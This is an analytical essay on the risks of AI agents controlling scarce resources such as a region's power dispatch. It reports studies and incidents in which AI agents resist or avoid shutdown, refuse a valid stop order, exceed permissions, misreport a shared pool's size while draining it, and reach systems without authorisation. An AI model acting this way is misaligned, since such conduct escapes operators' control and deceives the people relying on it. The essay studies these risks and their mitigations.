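V*_R is the most reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards under the reward function R, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit. So a state has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

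Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so it gets one random number, and its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and then stay gets the larger of two numbers, which averages 2/3. With three choices, the average is 3/4.

The main result is that an agent does best to keep such choices open under most ways of assigning rewards. For example, suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down or go on to one of three other permanent states. There are 24 ways of assigning four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown has the highest reward in only 6 of them, so an agent that cares about its long-run average reward does best to avoid shutdown in the other 18. With nine other states instead of three, it would do best to avoid shutdown in 90% of cases. Turner and colleagues proved a more general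 form of this by swapping rewards between states. They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, in which dying leads to a single final screen while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore make it best to avoid the ghosts, even if those rewards have nothing to do with the usual score.

Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, but they only conjectured that such policies would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, which leaves a large gap on control of scarce resources. The proof also gives equal weight to every assignment of rewards, while developers choose rewards with some care. It covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal. Even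 within the theory, most reward functions do not always favor the action that leads to more power. In one of their examples, an action leads to more power than its alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of reward functions.

Later work reduced some of these limits. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that an agent does not have to be optimal. It is enough for its decision-making to be retargetable, roughly meaning that changing its goal or another setting can redirect it to different outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to training. The reward for shutdown can be swapped with the reward for a state in which the agent keeps collecting reward, without changing any reward the agent received in training. Training therefore leaves open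 how the agent will treat shutdown in a new situation, and the agent is more likely to avoid it. This result depends on some assumptions about the training process.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. Most people could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. The path to catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad thinks the well-known cases of misdirected goals do not support this claim. In one case, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Such agents were very simple, whereas a language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Thorstad also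 asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused.

The logical point is right, but the chat with GPT-4o is weak evidence because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when it has tools and a task it cannot finish. The claim Thorstad criticizes, that AI would seek power over humanity, is also more extreme than anything the region has to worry about. An agent there could endanger the hospitals just by keeping permissions it no longer needed or ignoring one order to stop.

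Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position in between. Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The prediction is more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If that is correct, the two routes may reinforce each other, because an agent that people have put in charge of a region's electricity is closer to such power than one that runs a single generator.

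### How often trained agents overstep

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured the behaviour of trained agents directly. The researchers made seven language models the administrators of an isolated Linux computer and gave them ordinary maintenance jobs. They counted it as power-seeking if a model acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the job required. In each run, a model did ten jobs in a row and could remember the earlier ones. In some runs the researchers threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, in some they told it that the researchers would look for shortcuts, and in others they did both or neither. Each model did ten runs under each of these four conditions, for a total of 2,800 jobs.

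Another language model flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases looked more like confusion than power-seeking, because the model could see the list of upcoming jobs and started on them before anyone asked. The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common. The judge model flagged 1% of tasks with the threat alone and 2% with neither warning.

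To check that their method could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power in another 40 runs, and the judge flagged all of them. The judge could therefore recognise blatant cases, but the test gives little evidence of whether it could recognise subtle ones. The researchers had also tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, so the true rate of power-seeking could be higher under a stricter definition.

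The average combines very different rates for easy and hard tasks. Models overstepped in 1.0% of the tasks they finished in five turns or fewer, but in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 turns. Emergencies matter most and are likely to be hard tasks, so a rate measured on routine work could underestimate how often models would overstep in them.

Some models also rejected a legitimate order to stop. In the middle of a run, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert with the correct code and told the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. They scored this separately from power-seeking. Claude's refusals were understandable, because the alerts arrived as user messages and it treated them as possible tricks. An agent that obeyed anyone with the code would be easy to hijack. But if a dispatch agent behaved the same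 way, its operators might be unable to stop it with an order and have to cut off its access instead.

The benchmark can show how particular models behave in routine computer work, which is part of running any modern utility. Its results can't be used as a failure rate for a power grid, because the runs were short, the computer controlled nothing that people depended on, and developers have since released newer models. The models overstepped most often by changing the computer's environment without authorisation. Overstepping by acquiring resources was less than half as common.

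In the unplanned breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, agents gained unauthorised access to the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Sceptics blame lax containment and see no need to assume that the agents wanted power. Weak containment would explain how the agents could get in, but not by itself why they went beyond their permissions. Persistence with a task could explain that without any general drive for power. The sceptics' reading suggests the ordinary remedy of better containment, but this is only partly reassuring for infrastructure, because utilities can make containment mistakes too. Still, access to a company's systems gives agents much less control than the authority to make decisions about something people cannot do without.

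### What happens when agents share a resource

Agents may also take a larger share of a common resource after people have given them an advantage. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested this with a game based on an experiment with human players. Four agents running on the same language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round an agent can take up to $30, and whatever is left doubles, to a maximum of $120. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns a third of each dollar it takes and a quarter of each dollar left in the pool.

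In the basic game all four agents are equal. Borah then gave one of them more power:

- A boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took.
- A king also chooses last, and can take everything that remains.
- A king who can misreport also tells the others how large the pool is, truthfully or not.

Borah ran each game five times with each of 11 models and recorded how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds. This survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than in the game among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could misreport. Across the six models whose announcements Borah examined, the kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds.

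Taking everything was usually bad for the king too. If the other three agents take $15 each, $75 remains. A king who takes it all earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes nothing earns $18.75 a round, or $225 over 12 rounds if the others do not change their behaviour. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 of its test questions but still emptied the pool in the first round when it played the king, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the collapse. The kings running on GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool going in every run of the ordinary king game, so the outcome depended on the model as well as on its position.

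Borah gave the kings their power, so the game is not evidence that agents would acquire it themselves. It shows that some models misuse a position without checks even when restraint would benefit them. The other agents in the game could not negotiate with the king, punish it or remove it, whereas real infrastructure would usually have such checks. An agent that dispatches electricity also may have nothing to gain by keeping it. Humans behaved similarly in the original one-round experiment, where 19 human kings took $18.16 on average, compared with $17.40 for GPT-4o's kings in their first round.

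Inequality can also develop among agents that start as equals. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents working together on coding, planning and other reasoning tasks. The agents in each group had the same language model, instructions and tools. Across more than 1.5 million interactions, larger groups divided the work less evenly. In large groups, the most active tenth of the agents did up to 34% of the work, compared with 10% under an equal split.

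Venkatesh and Cui explain this with a feedback loop much like Shu and Wei's. When an agent picks an earlier result to build on, its chance of picking a particular one is proportional to x^β, where *x* is how much work already builds on that result. If β is 0, the amount of existing work makes no difference. If β is 1, a result with twice as much work built on it is twice as likely to be chosen next, and if β is 2, it is four times as likely. Agents whose results attract attention early therefore stay busy. Venkatesh and Cui found that this effect became stronger in larger groups.

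The chains of work that grew from a single result varied enormously in size. Their sizes followed a truncated power law,

P(x) ∝ x^(−α) × e^(−x/x_c)

where *x* is now the number of steps in a chain. For total effort, α was 2.22. This means that a chain ten times as long was about 166 times rarer, until limits such as memory and computing budgets, which the second factor represents, made the very longest chains rarer still. The largest had 1,320 steps. A few chains therefore took up much of the group's effort, and these chains also tended to branch out faster than the agents could combine their results.

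This study measured effort, not authority. An agent that does a third of a group's work may have no say over what the group decides, and in a power grid, fixed permissions can stop a busy agent from gaining control of more generators. The study does show that a few agents can become central without being better than the others or trying to become central. That could matter in the region if engineers let the agents pass requests to one another and then gave more permissions to whichever agent handled the most requests.

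Simple rules can also change this pattern. Venkatesh and Cui added a rule that made agents combine existing results whenever new branches got too far ahead. The busiest agents' share of the work fell, and the task success rate rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the kind of task and how the agents were connected. In the region, engineers could log which agent handles each request and limit each agent's share. They would then see work collecting in agent A before anyone had formally given it more authority.

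## How concentrated control could cause large-scale harm

Once a few AI agents control a scarce resource, one fault could disable several of them at once, or they could react to each other and turn a small problem into a large one. Operators might also be unable to correct a faulty agent because they cannot do without it. Over a longer period, people could lose their say over how society uses its resources, even if no agent malfunctions. The evidence is strongest for shared faults, which have already caused billions of dollars of damage in ordinary computing, and weakest for the gradual loss of human control.

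### One fault in several agents

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables or misdirects many systems because they share a component. In the region's emergency, agents A, B and D share a base model and control 95 of the 120 available units of power. If all three fail and supply nothing, at most 25 units remain, and the region needs 100. Agent C runs on a different model and fails independently of them. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing in any week. If the failures of A, B and D are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same week is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If their failures all come from faults in the shared model that disable all three at once, the chance is one in a hundred.

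| In one week | Independent failures | A, B and D always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average power lost | 1.2 units | 1.2 units |
| Chance that A, B and D all fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of any shortage | 3% | 2% |
| Average shortage | 0.41 units | 0.80 units |

The shared model doesn't change the average power lost, because each agent still fails 1% of the time. The average shortage nearly doubles, because the region's 20 spare units can cover much of the loss when one agent fails but little of it when three do. Shortages also become less frequent, so the region could have less warning of how bad the next failure will be.

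Agents A, B and D fail together about once in a thousand weeks even if only a tenth of each agent's failures come from the shared model. That is a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent.

Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem if they all run on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove this for a large fleet of agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but they write for themselves. They describe the loss caused by agent *k* as

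L_k = a_k·M·B + ξ_k

B is 1 if a shared fault occurs and 0 if it doesn't, M is the damage it does, and a_k is how exposed the agent is to it. The last term, ξ_k, is the loss from the agent's own independent faults. Nagaraj and Lee then look at the average loss per agent in the worst periods, a measure that banks call expected shortfall. As the fleet grows, this measure approaches

M·p/(1 − τ) + μ

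where *p* is the chance of the shared fault, 1 − τ is the fraction of periods that count as the worst, and μ is the average loss from an agent's own faults. In their example, the shared fault occurs in 3% of periods and costs one unit per agent, and the agents' own faults cost 0.15 on average. Three-fifths of the worst 5% of periods therefore include the shared fault, and the average loss in them is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 units. Without the shared fault, it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew, because bad luck at some agents would be offset by good luck at others.

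Adding copies reduces the loss until it nears this floor. In a separate simulation of customer-service agents, Nagaraj and Lee calculated how much money a firm would need per agent to cover all but the worst 1% of losses. The firm would need $2,245 for a single agent and $153 for each of 256 independent agents, but $782 for each of 256 agents running on the same model.

The proof assumes that the fault hits the whole fleet in the same period, that the agents' other losses are independent, and that the shared fault is no more common than the worst cases being measured. The first assumption fits a bad update, but it fits less well if a fault appears only with unusual inputs, because different agents may meet those at different times. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, and they accept that the probability of a shared fault is the hardest number to estimate, since there may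 have been only one such event, or none.

The floor falls if the agents run on different models. If half the fleet in the example moves to a second model whose faults are independent of the first, the loss in the worst 5% of periods drops from 0.75 to about 0.66. With ten such models, it drops to about 0.32. These reductions depend heavily on whether different models actually fail independently.

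### How independent are different models?

Researchers have studied whether models make the same mistakes mostly with exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42% compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

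*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

Some of this agreement doesn't come from anything the models share, because a question may have one very tempting wrong answer. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that the amount of excess agreement depends heavily on how researchers expect independent models to behave, and on which models and questions they include. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for tempting answers by using the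 mistakes of other models as a baseline. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more errors than expected. They also used a compression program to look for common patterns in the text that two models wrote. The pairs with the fewest common patterns had about half as much excess agreement as the pairs with the most. Their correction relies on each model's overall error rate, so some of the remaining overlap may reflect questions that are hard for every model.

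The test that most closely resembles an engineer's use of backups is in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then combined the programs by majority vote. Voting among five programs from different models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that expected improvement.

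When models share an error, their answers may give no sign of doubt. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed six of 46 hard science questions, and they usually repeated the same wrong answer when asked again. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

None of these studies measured how often two dispatch agents would fail together, and an error on a law exam is very different from a mistake in running a grid. But the studies are a good reason not to treat agent C as fully independent. If C also fails in 20% of the weeks when the shared model fails, the region loses all four agents once in 500 weeks, compared with once in 10,000 if C is independent.

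### The CrowdStrike outage

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows how much harm a shared fault can cause, though it did not involve AI agents. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows on computers at thousands of separate organisations. On 19 July, the company released a small update that made the software look for a 21st input when it had only 20, and the resulting memory error crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

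CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many computers crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand, which took days. Parametrix, a company that analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at $500 million. Parametrix's estimate is nearly four times Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control.

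Sending the update to 1% of the computers first might have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the same kind of staged rollout for AI agents because it reduces the share of the fleet that a bad update can reach. It would work less well for faults that take time to show. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but a dispatch agent that misjudges extreme cold could pass a summer trial.

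Irreversible decisions need protection before the agent acts. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, 1% of agents cause an irreversible accident in a normal period and 50% do when the shared fault strikes. The average loss in the worst periods is about 0.30 units per agent. Halving the share of agents exposed to the fault reduces that loss to 0.16, but more checking doesn't reduce it, because checking by their definition happens after the action. Requiring a person to approve the order first counts as prevention, which does lower the loss.

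### Agents that react to each other

A cascade can begin without any shared fault. In the region, all four agents might have a rule to hold back some power when supplies look uncertain. A false alarm makes each of them hold back 4 units, which leaves 104 and is still enough. But each agent also sees the others holding back, and responds by holding back another 0.6 units for every unit that the others have withheld on average. The amount that each agent withholds, *x*, then grows until

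x = 4 + 0.6x

which gives 10 units each, or 40 in total. The region now has only 80 of the 100 units it needs, although no generator has failed and every agent has followed its rule. The shortage begins after a single round of reactions. If a round takes a second, it begins before an operator could read the alarm.

Nagaraj and Lee use the same kind of equation. If agents respond to each other with strength λ, their reactions multiply the original loss by 1/(1 − λ), which is 2.5 when λ is 0.6 and 10 when λ is 0.9. They also show that using different models may not help. If agents become more responsive to each other under stress, their losses rise together even if they have no software in common. In their example, λ is 0.1 in normal periods and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful. The average loss is 0.17 across all periods and 0.29 in the worst 5%.

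Nobody has yet tested whether AI agents become more responsive under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. The nearest experiment they cite, by Hansen and Lee in 2025, is fairly reassuring. In it, language models played a trading game that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. The models relied on their own information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals, and were less likely to follow the crowd. But when instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. An operator's instructions may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

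A fault or an attack can also pass directly from agent to agent. To estimate how far it spreads, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the number of agents each agent can reach by the chance of passing the fault on. The outbreak stays small if the result is below 1, but above 1 it can spread to much of the fleet, reaching 31% at 1.2 and 80% at 2. Splitting the fleet into 16 isolated groups would reduce the 80% to 5% if the fault starts in only one place, but an attacker could start it in several.

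Agents can also spread a harmful action by asking each other to take it. If network connections contribute 0.8 to the result and these requests contribute 0.4, the total is 1.2, so a fleet whose network looks safe could still have a large outbreak. Adding the two numbers is valid only if an agent that has agreed to a request can then spread the action by both routes. These results are also for very large fleets with random connections, so they are of little use for four dispatch agents.

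Financial markets have had cascades among much simpler programs. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a large US investor used an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. US regulators later found that high-speed traders had passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, trading more than 27,000 of them in 14 seconds. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% at its lowest point that day and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The futures began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

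Power grids cannot pause in the same way, because supply has to match demand at every moment. But engineers can limit how far an agent may change its output without approval. If no agent in the region could withhold more than 5 units without a person's approval, together they could withhold at most 20, and the region would still have the 100 it needs. The limit has to be automatic, as the pause was in 2010.

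### When switching off costs too much

Since switching off the region's agents would leave the hospitals without power for four hours, the operators may have to accept the agents' bad decisions to avoid the greater harm of an outage. This gives the agents leverage even if they don't threaten anyone or have goals.

Suppose the operators suspect a serious fault in the shared model. They expect that switching off the agents would cut power for four hours and kill 10 patients, and that the fault, if it strikes, would kill 100 people. Switching off saves lives on average only if the chance of the fault striking is above 10%. If the operators think the chance is 5% each month and consider only the month ahead, they will leave the agents running every month. Over a year, however, the chance that the fault strikes at least once is 46%, so waiting leads to 46 expected deaths, compared with 10 from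 switching off at the start.

The shared model makes faults harder to correct. The operators could take D alone offline for repairs without causing a shortage, because the other three agents control exactly 100 units. But a fault in the shared model affects A, B and D, and taking all three offline would leave only 25 units. The operators could repair one agent at a time, but the agents awaiting repair would keep running with the fault.

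Someone could also use this leverage on purpose. A hacker who took over agent A, or a supplier in a contract dispute, could threaten to withhold 45 units of power. An agent pursuing its own goals could do the same, but the evidence for this is thin because the models that refused orders to stop in the SysAdmin benchmark had no such leverage.

Leverage over operators also weakens regulators. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation usually relies on a company understanding the risks of its work and being able to control them. With AI agents, the developer may know a model's weaknesses but not how a customer will use it, and the customer doesn't know the weaknesses. Companies in between adapt the model and may add risks that neither can see. Operators who have to decide whether to switch off may therefore lack the information to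 judge how likely the fault is.

Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event can no longer manage risk effectively. That may be too strong for agents that companies can easily replace, since the prospect of a fine still gives a company a reason to test them. The conclusion is more convincing for the region, where a regulator could threaten to ban the agents, but everyone would know that a ban would cut off the hospitals.

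If a tested alternative could take over before the hospitals ran out of power, the operators could switch the agent off on a slight suspicion. The basic mechanism does not depend on assumptions about advanced AI. It requires only that people cannot go without the service for as long as it takes to replace the agent. We lack evidence on how long operators would tolerate a suspected fault.

### Losing influence without a failure

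*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of society without a sudden takeover or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy's income, and consumer spending is about 70% of its output, so companies have to employ people and sell them things they want.

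If AI does the work more cheaply, that second reason disappears. Competition pushes companies to delegate work to AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argue. Workers may stop learning skills even before AI can replace them. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from AI can spend the money to influence politics and public opinion.

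Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps through investments or government payments, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions about what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

AI-run businesses could leave people with less electricity even if people spend more on it. Suppose a market has 100 units of power, people account for 90% of the spending and AI-run businesses for 10%, and each side gets power in proportion to what it spends. If people's spending grows by 3% a year and the businesses' spending by 40%, after ten years people spend a third more but get only 29 units. If the supply of power tripled over the same period, they would get 88 units, almost as many as the 90 they started with. The argument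 is therefore strongest for resources whose supply cannot grow quickly.

The most common objection is that power would pass to the people who own the AI systems, not to the systems themselves. Shareholders would receive the profits and could tell the companies to do something else. Defenders of the argument reply that shareholders already know little about what their companies do. Even an owner who saw the harm might be unable to stop it, because a company that gave up a profitable practice would lose business to rivals that kept it.

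The reply explains how owners could fail to prevent harm, but not how they would lose their money. Critics have asked for a concrete scenario in which every step is plausible and no human ends up in charge, and the argument still lacks one. Whether human owners or machines end up in control may matter less to most people than it seems. Someone who owns no shares would have little say over electricity in either case, though a small group of human owners might be easier to tax or vote against than an economy of competing machines.

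Critics also doubt that voters would let things get so bad, since a politician could easily campaign against a system that left people without heating. Defenders point to climate change, where governments have known about a serious danger for decades and still done too little. The comparison works better for relative disempowerment, which people might hardly notice in a growing economy, than for widespread power cuts in people's homes, which would be much harder to ignore.

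*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios and points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. A major accident, a recession or a strict law could break that pattern. An interruption would give people time to respond, but it would not by itself bring back the engineers and institutions they had already lost.

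Direct evidence is scarce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searches real chatbot conversations for a smaller version of the problem, where an assistant distorts a person's beliefs or leads them to judgments that are not really their own. The paper suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent agents. If such teams are more productive but act less on human values, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still appear to be doing it. This is a plausible first step, but a person can stop using a chatbot, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about changes nobody can reverse.

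The economic figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite do not show that this process is under way. Labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through several waves of automation. They expect AI to be different because it could replace people in almost every kind of mental work, including the new jobs that earlier machines created. A long fall in labour's share would support the first part of their argument, but it would not show whether AI systems or their owners had gained the influence that workers lost.

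## The objection that human institutions already concentrate control

Most of the dangers described so far would also exist if people allocated the resources. Countries already rely on one central bank to settle large payments, a few clearing houses to complete financial trades, one operator to balance each regional grid and a handful of cloud companies for computing. Nobody could quickly replace any of these institutions, and a serious mistake at one can harm millions of people. Yet few people would call a central bank a catastrophic risk. Critics therefore ask why the same degree of control should be so much more alarming when software has it.

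Societies also have good reasons to concentrate these functions. If 1,000 banks paid one another directly, with a separate connection for every pair, they would have to maintain 499,500 connections. Through a central system they need only 1,000. The central operator can also see when one bank owes money to all the others. When something breaks, everyone knows whom to call, and a regulator can inspect one operator more thoroughly than fifty. An AI system running such a service would offer the same advantages, and it might make fewer mistakes than people do.

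### Fedwire

Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, shows how much concentration a country will accept. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that it carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. That is about $4.6 trillion a day. A single transfer can be just under $10 billion. *Federal Reserve Banks Payment System Updates* (Forvis Mazars, 2025) describes these transfers as "immediate, final, and irrevocable".

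Private systems could not take over all of this work. The largest, CHIPS, handled an average of $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *CHIPS Payment System Gained 9% in Average Daily Value in 2025*. To carry Fedwire's payments as well as its own, it would have to handle more than three times that value. CHIPS also partly depends on Fedwire, because its members use Fedwire to fund their CHIPS accounts each day.

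But officials already treat Fedwire's concentration as a risk factor, even though people are in charge of it, and this weakens the critics' example. Mueller reports that banks, the Treasury and the Fed have spent years developing other ways to move money in case of a disastrous outage. This year, banks warned that advanced AI models could leave Fedwire vulnerable, which helped persuade Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to take a larger role in AI policy.

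Fedwire also gives the Fed less authority than the system's size suggests. The Fed could block payments by stopping the system, but the banks decide whom to pay and the Fed carries out their instructions. The region's four dispatch agents are more like a grid operator that has to choose which districts to cut off during a shortage.

### The November 2026 outages

Several large American systems failed within five days in November 2026. On Thursday the 12th, Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and Copilot stopped working properly for hours. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the country, and on Monday a fault at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, delayed payments. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence was the cause.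 Mullin also called the incidents unrelated and was 98% certain they weren't cyberattacks.

The causes were ordinary. Microsoft blamed a technical problem during an upgrade and saw no sign that AI agents were responsible, while JPMorgan found a software bug, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced the bug to a software release from that morning.

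Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) traces the FAA's failure to a router that a technician for the contractor L3Harris tried to install at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a defect, and carried on despite trouble with the router's settings. This sent far too much traffic through a backup copper line. Older equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and the disruption spread to 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days.

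None of this required an AI agent. Anyone judging an AI-run service should therefore compare it with the actual record of human-run services, which includes a nationwide halt to air travel caused by one bad installation.

But people also limited the damage. Some radio and radar links kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft landed safely. L3Harris stabilized the network by blocking two sites, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, and flights resumed less than five hours after the trouble began. JPMorgan's payments returned to normal the same evening. The Federal Reserve's systems worked normally during JPMorgan's outage, according to WOKV's *Some US banks reporting technical issues, delays with online transactions* (2026), so other banks could keep paying one another.

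### What keeps human concentration tolerable

People who run an essential service usually have to answer for it when it fails. On 1 December the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told a congressional committee, "We had a bad installation." The next day Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris and an audit of the FAA's oversight. A contractor in this position may lose its contract or face lawsuits, which gives it a reason to be careful next time.

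People can also remove whoever is in charge without shutting down the service. Jerome Powell was chair of the Federal Reserve in April 2026 and had left the post by late June, while Fedwire kept running. In the region, the decision-maker and the service are the same software, so removing the agents stops the dispatch for 12 hours. Removal is a weaker protection at central banks than at most public bodies, because many countries deliberately make it hard for politicians to dismiss central bankers. Those countries rely more on laws that limit what the bank may do.

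Institutions also change slowly, which gives other people time to object. In October 2025 the Fed announced that Fedwire would open on Sundays and weekday holidays "no earlier than 2028" (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed to expand Fedwire, NSS operations to Sundays, holidays*, 2025). Opening seven days a week would take at least two more years and another round of public comment (Fed notice, Federal Register, 2025).

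When a public system fails, its operator can often soften the effects. An "operational error" stopped the Fed's payment services for several hours in 2021, and The Seattle Times' *Fed services were disrupted Wednesday* called the incident "more of a blip than a crisis". Guy LeBas, a strategist who had once worked with the Fed's systems, thought the solution was to fix the server and stay open two hours later. A central bank can also lend to a bank whose incoming payments are late. A power outage is harder to make up for, because restoring electricity later doesn't meet a hospital's need for it during the outage.

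These protections sometimes fail. A hardware fault stopped T2, the European Central Bank's equivalent of Fedwire, for seven hours in 2025 and delayed salaries and welfare payments for thousands of people. The Paypers' *ECB's T2 payment system hit by second outage* (2026) reports that one faulty software update disrupted T2 twice in eight days in 2026. T2's operators evidently had not fixed the problem after the first disruption, although they had strong reasons to.

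### How AI agents might be different

Machines already move money much faster than anyone can check it. Fedwire handles about $3.5 billion a minute over its 22-hour day, but the rules it follows change slowly. An AI agent with decision authority, by contrast, could change how it allocates a resource as quickly as it carries out the allocation, so nobody would have time to object.

How fast an AI system can change priorities is partly a design choice. Engineers could let a dispatch agent adjust supply every second but require a person to approve any change in which buildings come first. This would restore much of the protection that slow institutions provide, but it would help least in an emergency, when priorities may have to change within minutes.

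A more serious difference is that AI systems can be identical copies. Human institutions can fail together too, usually because they share equipment or rules. After the November outage, the FAA switched off the same function on more than 60 other routers. But if a manual contains a dangerous instruction, some of the hundreds of employees who use it may notice. Copies of one model are likely to interpret the instruction in the same way. Once engineers find the mistake, though, they can correct every copy at once, whereas retraining hundreds of employees could take months.

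Critics also point out that human reasoning is hard to inspect. An official may lie about a decision or misremember it. Software can keep a record of everything it received and did, and engineers can test a copy on many simulated shortages, which they can't do with an official. These are real advantages, but a record of an agent's actions may not show why it took them, and a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. Investigators also need access to the records. Duffy complained that L3Harris had not handed over the FAA's network logs, while the company replied that officials had been able to see them since 14 November.

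Sanctions work differently for AI agents because courts cannot usefully fine or imprison them. The law can punish the company that runs an agent, which may be enough if the company understands the agent and can pay for the harm. A company with $200 million in assets can pay for at most 4% of $5 billion in damage, whether its human staff or its AI agents caused it. But a human engineer who ignores a safety rule also risks their career and perhaps prison, and part of this personal incentive to follow the rule disappears when an agent takes over the job.

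The critics' best reply is that engineers can roll software back to an earlier version or replace it, which can make a bad agent much easier to remove than a bad official. But a rollback does not reverse a payment that is already final, and it works only if the earlier version is still compatible with the systems around it. Replacement helps only if a substitute is ready in time, and the region has none. A region that depended on one irreplaceable team of engineers would have the same problem.

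### Fewer people who can refuse

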